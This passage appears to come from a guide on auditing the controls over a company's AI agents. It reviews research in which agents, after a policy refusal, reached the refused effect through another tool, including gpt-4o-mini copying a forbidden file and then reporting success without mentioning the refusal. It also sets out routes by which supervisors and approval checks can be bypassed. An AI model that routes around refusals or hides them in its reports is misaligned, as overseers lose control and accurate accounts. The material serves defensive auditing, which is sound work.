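Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should cover both what agents do and which unauthorised effects remain possible. Chen and colleagues measure only the possible effects. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) measured what agents did in 43 simulated tasks where a policy refused an agent's first attempt and a second tool could produce the same effect. The tasks involved no attacker, and the refusal message clearly identified the policy as its source.

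On the 35 tasks with ordinary requests, the nine models still produced the refused effect in 3 to 30 percent of runs. When the refusal also suggested another tool, the rate rose to between 46 and 100 percent for seven of the models. The rates for the other two hardly changed, but those models were also worse at finding another way after an ordinary technical fault. Agents also bypassed 60 percent of payment refusals when the message suggested another tool.

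These rates apply only where a second route exists, because Lian and colleagues built one into every task. The models were cheap, and stronger models may behave differently. Still, the company can't count on a worker to treat a refusal as final, and it may not find out when the worker uses another route. In a test with real software, gpt-4o-mini copied a customer file to a forbidden folder in 9 of 10 runs with a hint and in none of the runs without one. All nine times, it told the user that the job was done and didn't mention the refusal.

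Lian and colleagues propose that the software running the agent record what it refused and block any later call that would produce the same result. In tests on four models, deleting the hints from refusals cut the rate among high-risk actions from 63 to 18 percent, and adding this record cut it to zero. The agents still recovered from 82 percent of technical faults, compared with 83 percent without any defence. If the company's gateway refuses a payment to an account, it should therefore refuse every other payment to that account during the task, and its message should not suggest what to try next.

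The memory works only for calls that pass through the gateway, and only if somebody has recorded which tools can produce which effects.

### What a count of participants leaves out

Chen and colleagues supplied the approvals themselves, so no reviewer judged anything in their study. Their figures would be the same however many requests Guardian refused, and whether or not it refused the right ones. A reviewer that approves everything therefore still counts as a full participant. Evidence of how well reviewers judge requests has to come from the earlier results on their errors.

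The count also treats participants as separate even when they fail together. If the company adds a second supervisor that runs the same model on the same evidence, *m* rises from two to three, though an invoice that fools one will often fool the other. A supervisor and a worker it has talked into proposing a payment also count as two participants, because both have to act. Every outcome carries the same weight, so removing a browser cookie counts as much as deploying software. Only two of the 599 outcomes, placing an order and cancelling it, fall under business commitments. Chen and colleagues note that others can use different weights, and a company worried about payments would need its own list of outcomes.

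In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) of the security company Havenlon address part of the problem of shared failure. They also look for minimal groups, but they count trust domains, which are sets of components under the same control. Three approvers that one administrator can reset count as one participant, because that administrator can produce all three approvals.

Chen and colleagues hold a system's settings fixed, so they don't count a person switching Codex to Full Access as a route. Wu and colleagues also count routes that change the rules, so they include anyone who can edit a policy, replace a credential, install an update or use a recovery procedure. In their example, a device signs documents only when one party sends a command and another accepts it, but a third party that maintains the device can install new software and sign alone. The minimal groups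 that can sign are the first two parties together and the maintainer alone.

The test for any check is whether one party can alter its rule, supply everything it examines, switch it off, or bypass it. A supervisor can fail the second part of this test even when the gateway works correctly. If the bookkeeping agent writes the draft, selects the invoice and maintains the supplier record, it controls all the evidence, and a supervisor that approves whatever matches adds no independent check.

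In Havenlon's own protocol, Wu and colleagues found that the normal route needs five trust domains, while a route through certificate replacement needs only three. They analyzed documents and did not test a deployed system, but the finding shows why an audit should cover recovery procedures, which people tend to design for convenience.

### Auditing the company's payments

The company can apply all this without special software, because it has only three agents and a few outcomes that matter.

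1. List the outcomes as results, with amounts and periods. "A payment above $1,000" is too narrow, because a worker can split the payment.
2. For each outcome, write down who is supposed to take part.
3. List every route to it. This includes each agent's tools, every credential it can read, the helpers it can start, and the ways to change the rules or recover an account.
4. Try each route with something harmless, such as a payment of one cent to another account that the company owns.
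5. Count principals under the same control as one, and compare the smallest working group with the intended one.

The third step takes the most work. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an effect contract, which describes what data the tool may read or send, who may receive that data, and what the tool may change. An incomplete contract would leave out a route, and somebody has to update the contract whenever the tool changes.

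Suppose each worker has only the tools for its own job, and the audit covers four outcomes:

| Outcome | Intended group | Other route found | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved supplier receives $4,200 within a week | Bookkeeping agent, supervisor | Five payments of $840 over three days | Bookkeeping agent |
| An account new to the company receives $4,200 | Finance director, bookkeeping agent, supervisor | An old bank key in a file | Bookkeeping agent |
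| Somebody deletes the purchase records | Bookkeeping agent, supervisor | None | Bookkeeping agent, supervisor |
| A contract reaches an outsider | Mail agent, supervisor | Uploading it through a web browser | Mail agent |

The company believed that these outcomes needed 2.25 participants on average. They actually need

$$\bar m = \frac{1 + 1 + 2 + 1}{4} = 1.25$$

The bookkeeping agent's score is 0.625 and the supervisor's is only 0.125, since the supervisor is necessary for just one of the four.

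The company can set a weekly limit of $4,000 on unreviewed payments, cancel the old key at the bank and block uploads from the mail agent's browser. These repairs raise the average to the intended 2.25, lower the bookkeeping agent's score to 0.333 and raise the supervisor's to 0.458. None of them involves the supervisor. Using a better model as the supervisor would not have changed any of these figures, because three of the four routes bypassed it.

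The company might reasonably leave the first route open, since it set the daily limit knowing that workers could spend up to it. That reason doesn't apply to the old key, because nobody decided to let the bookkeeping agent pay strangers.

The table still leaves out the administrator. Someone who can edit the supervisor list and open the vault can cause all four outcomes alone, which would lower the average to one. Requiring a second person for both tasks fixes this only if neither person can reset the other's login.
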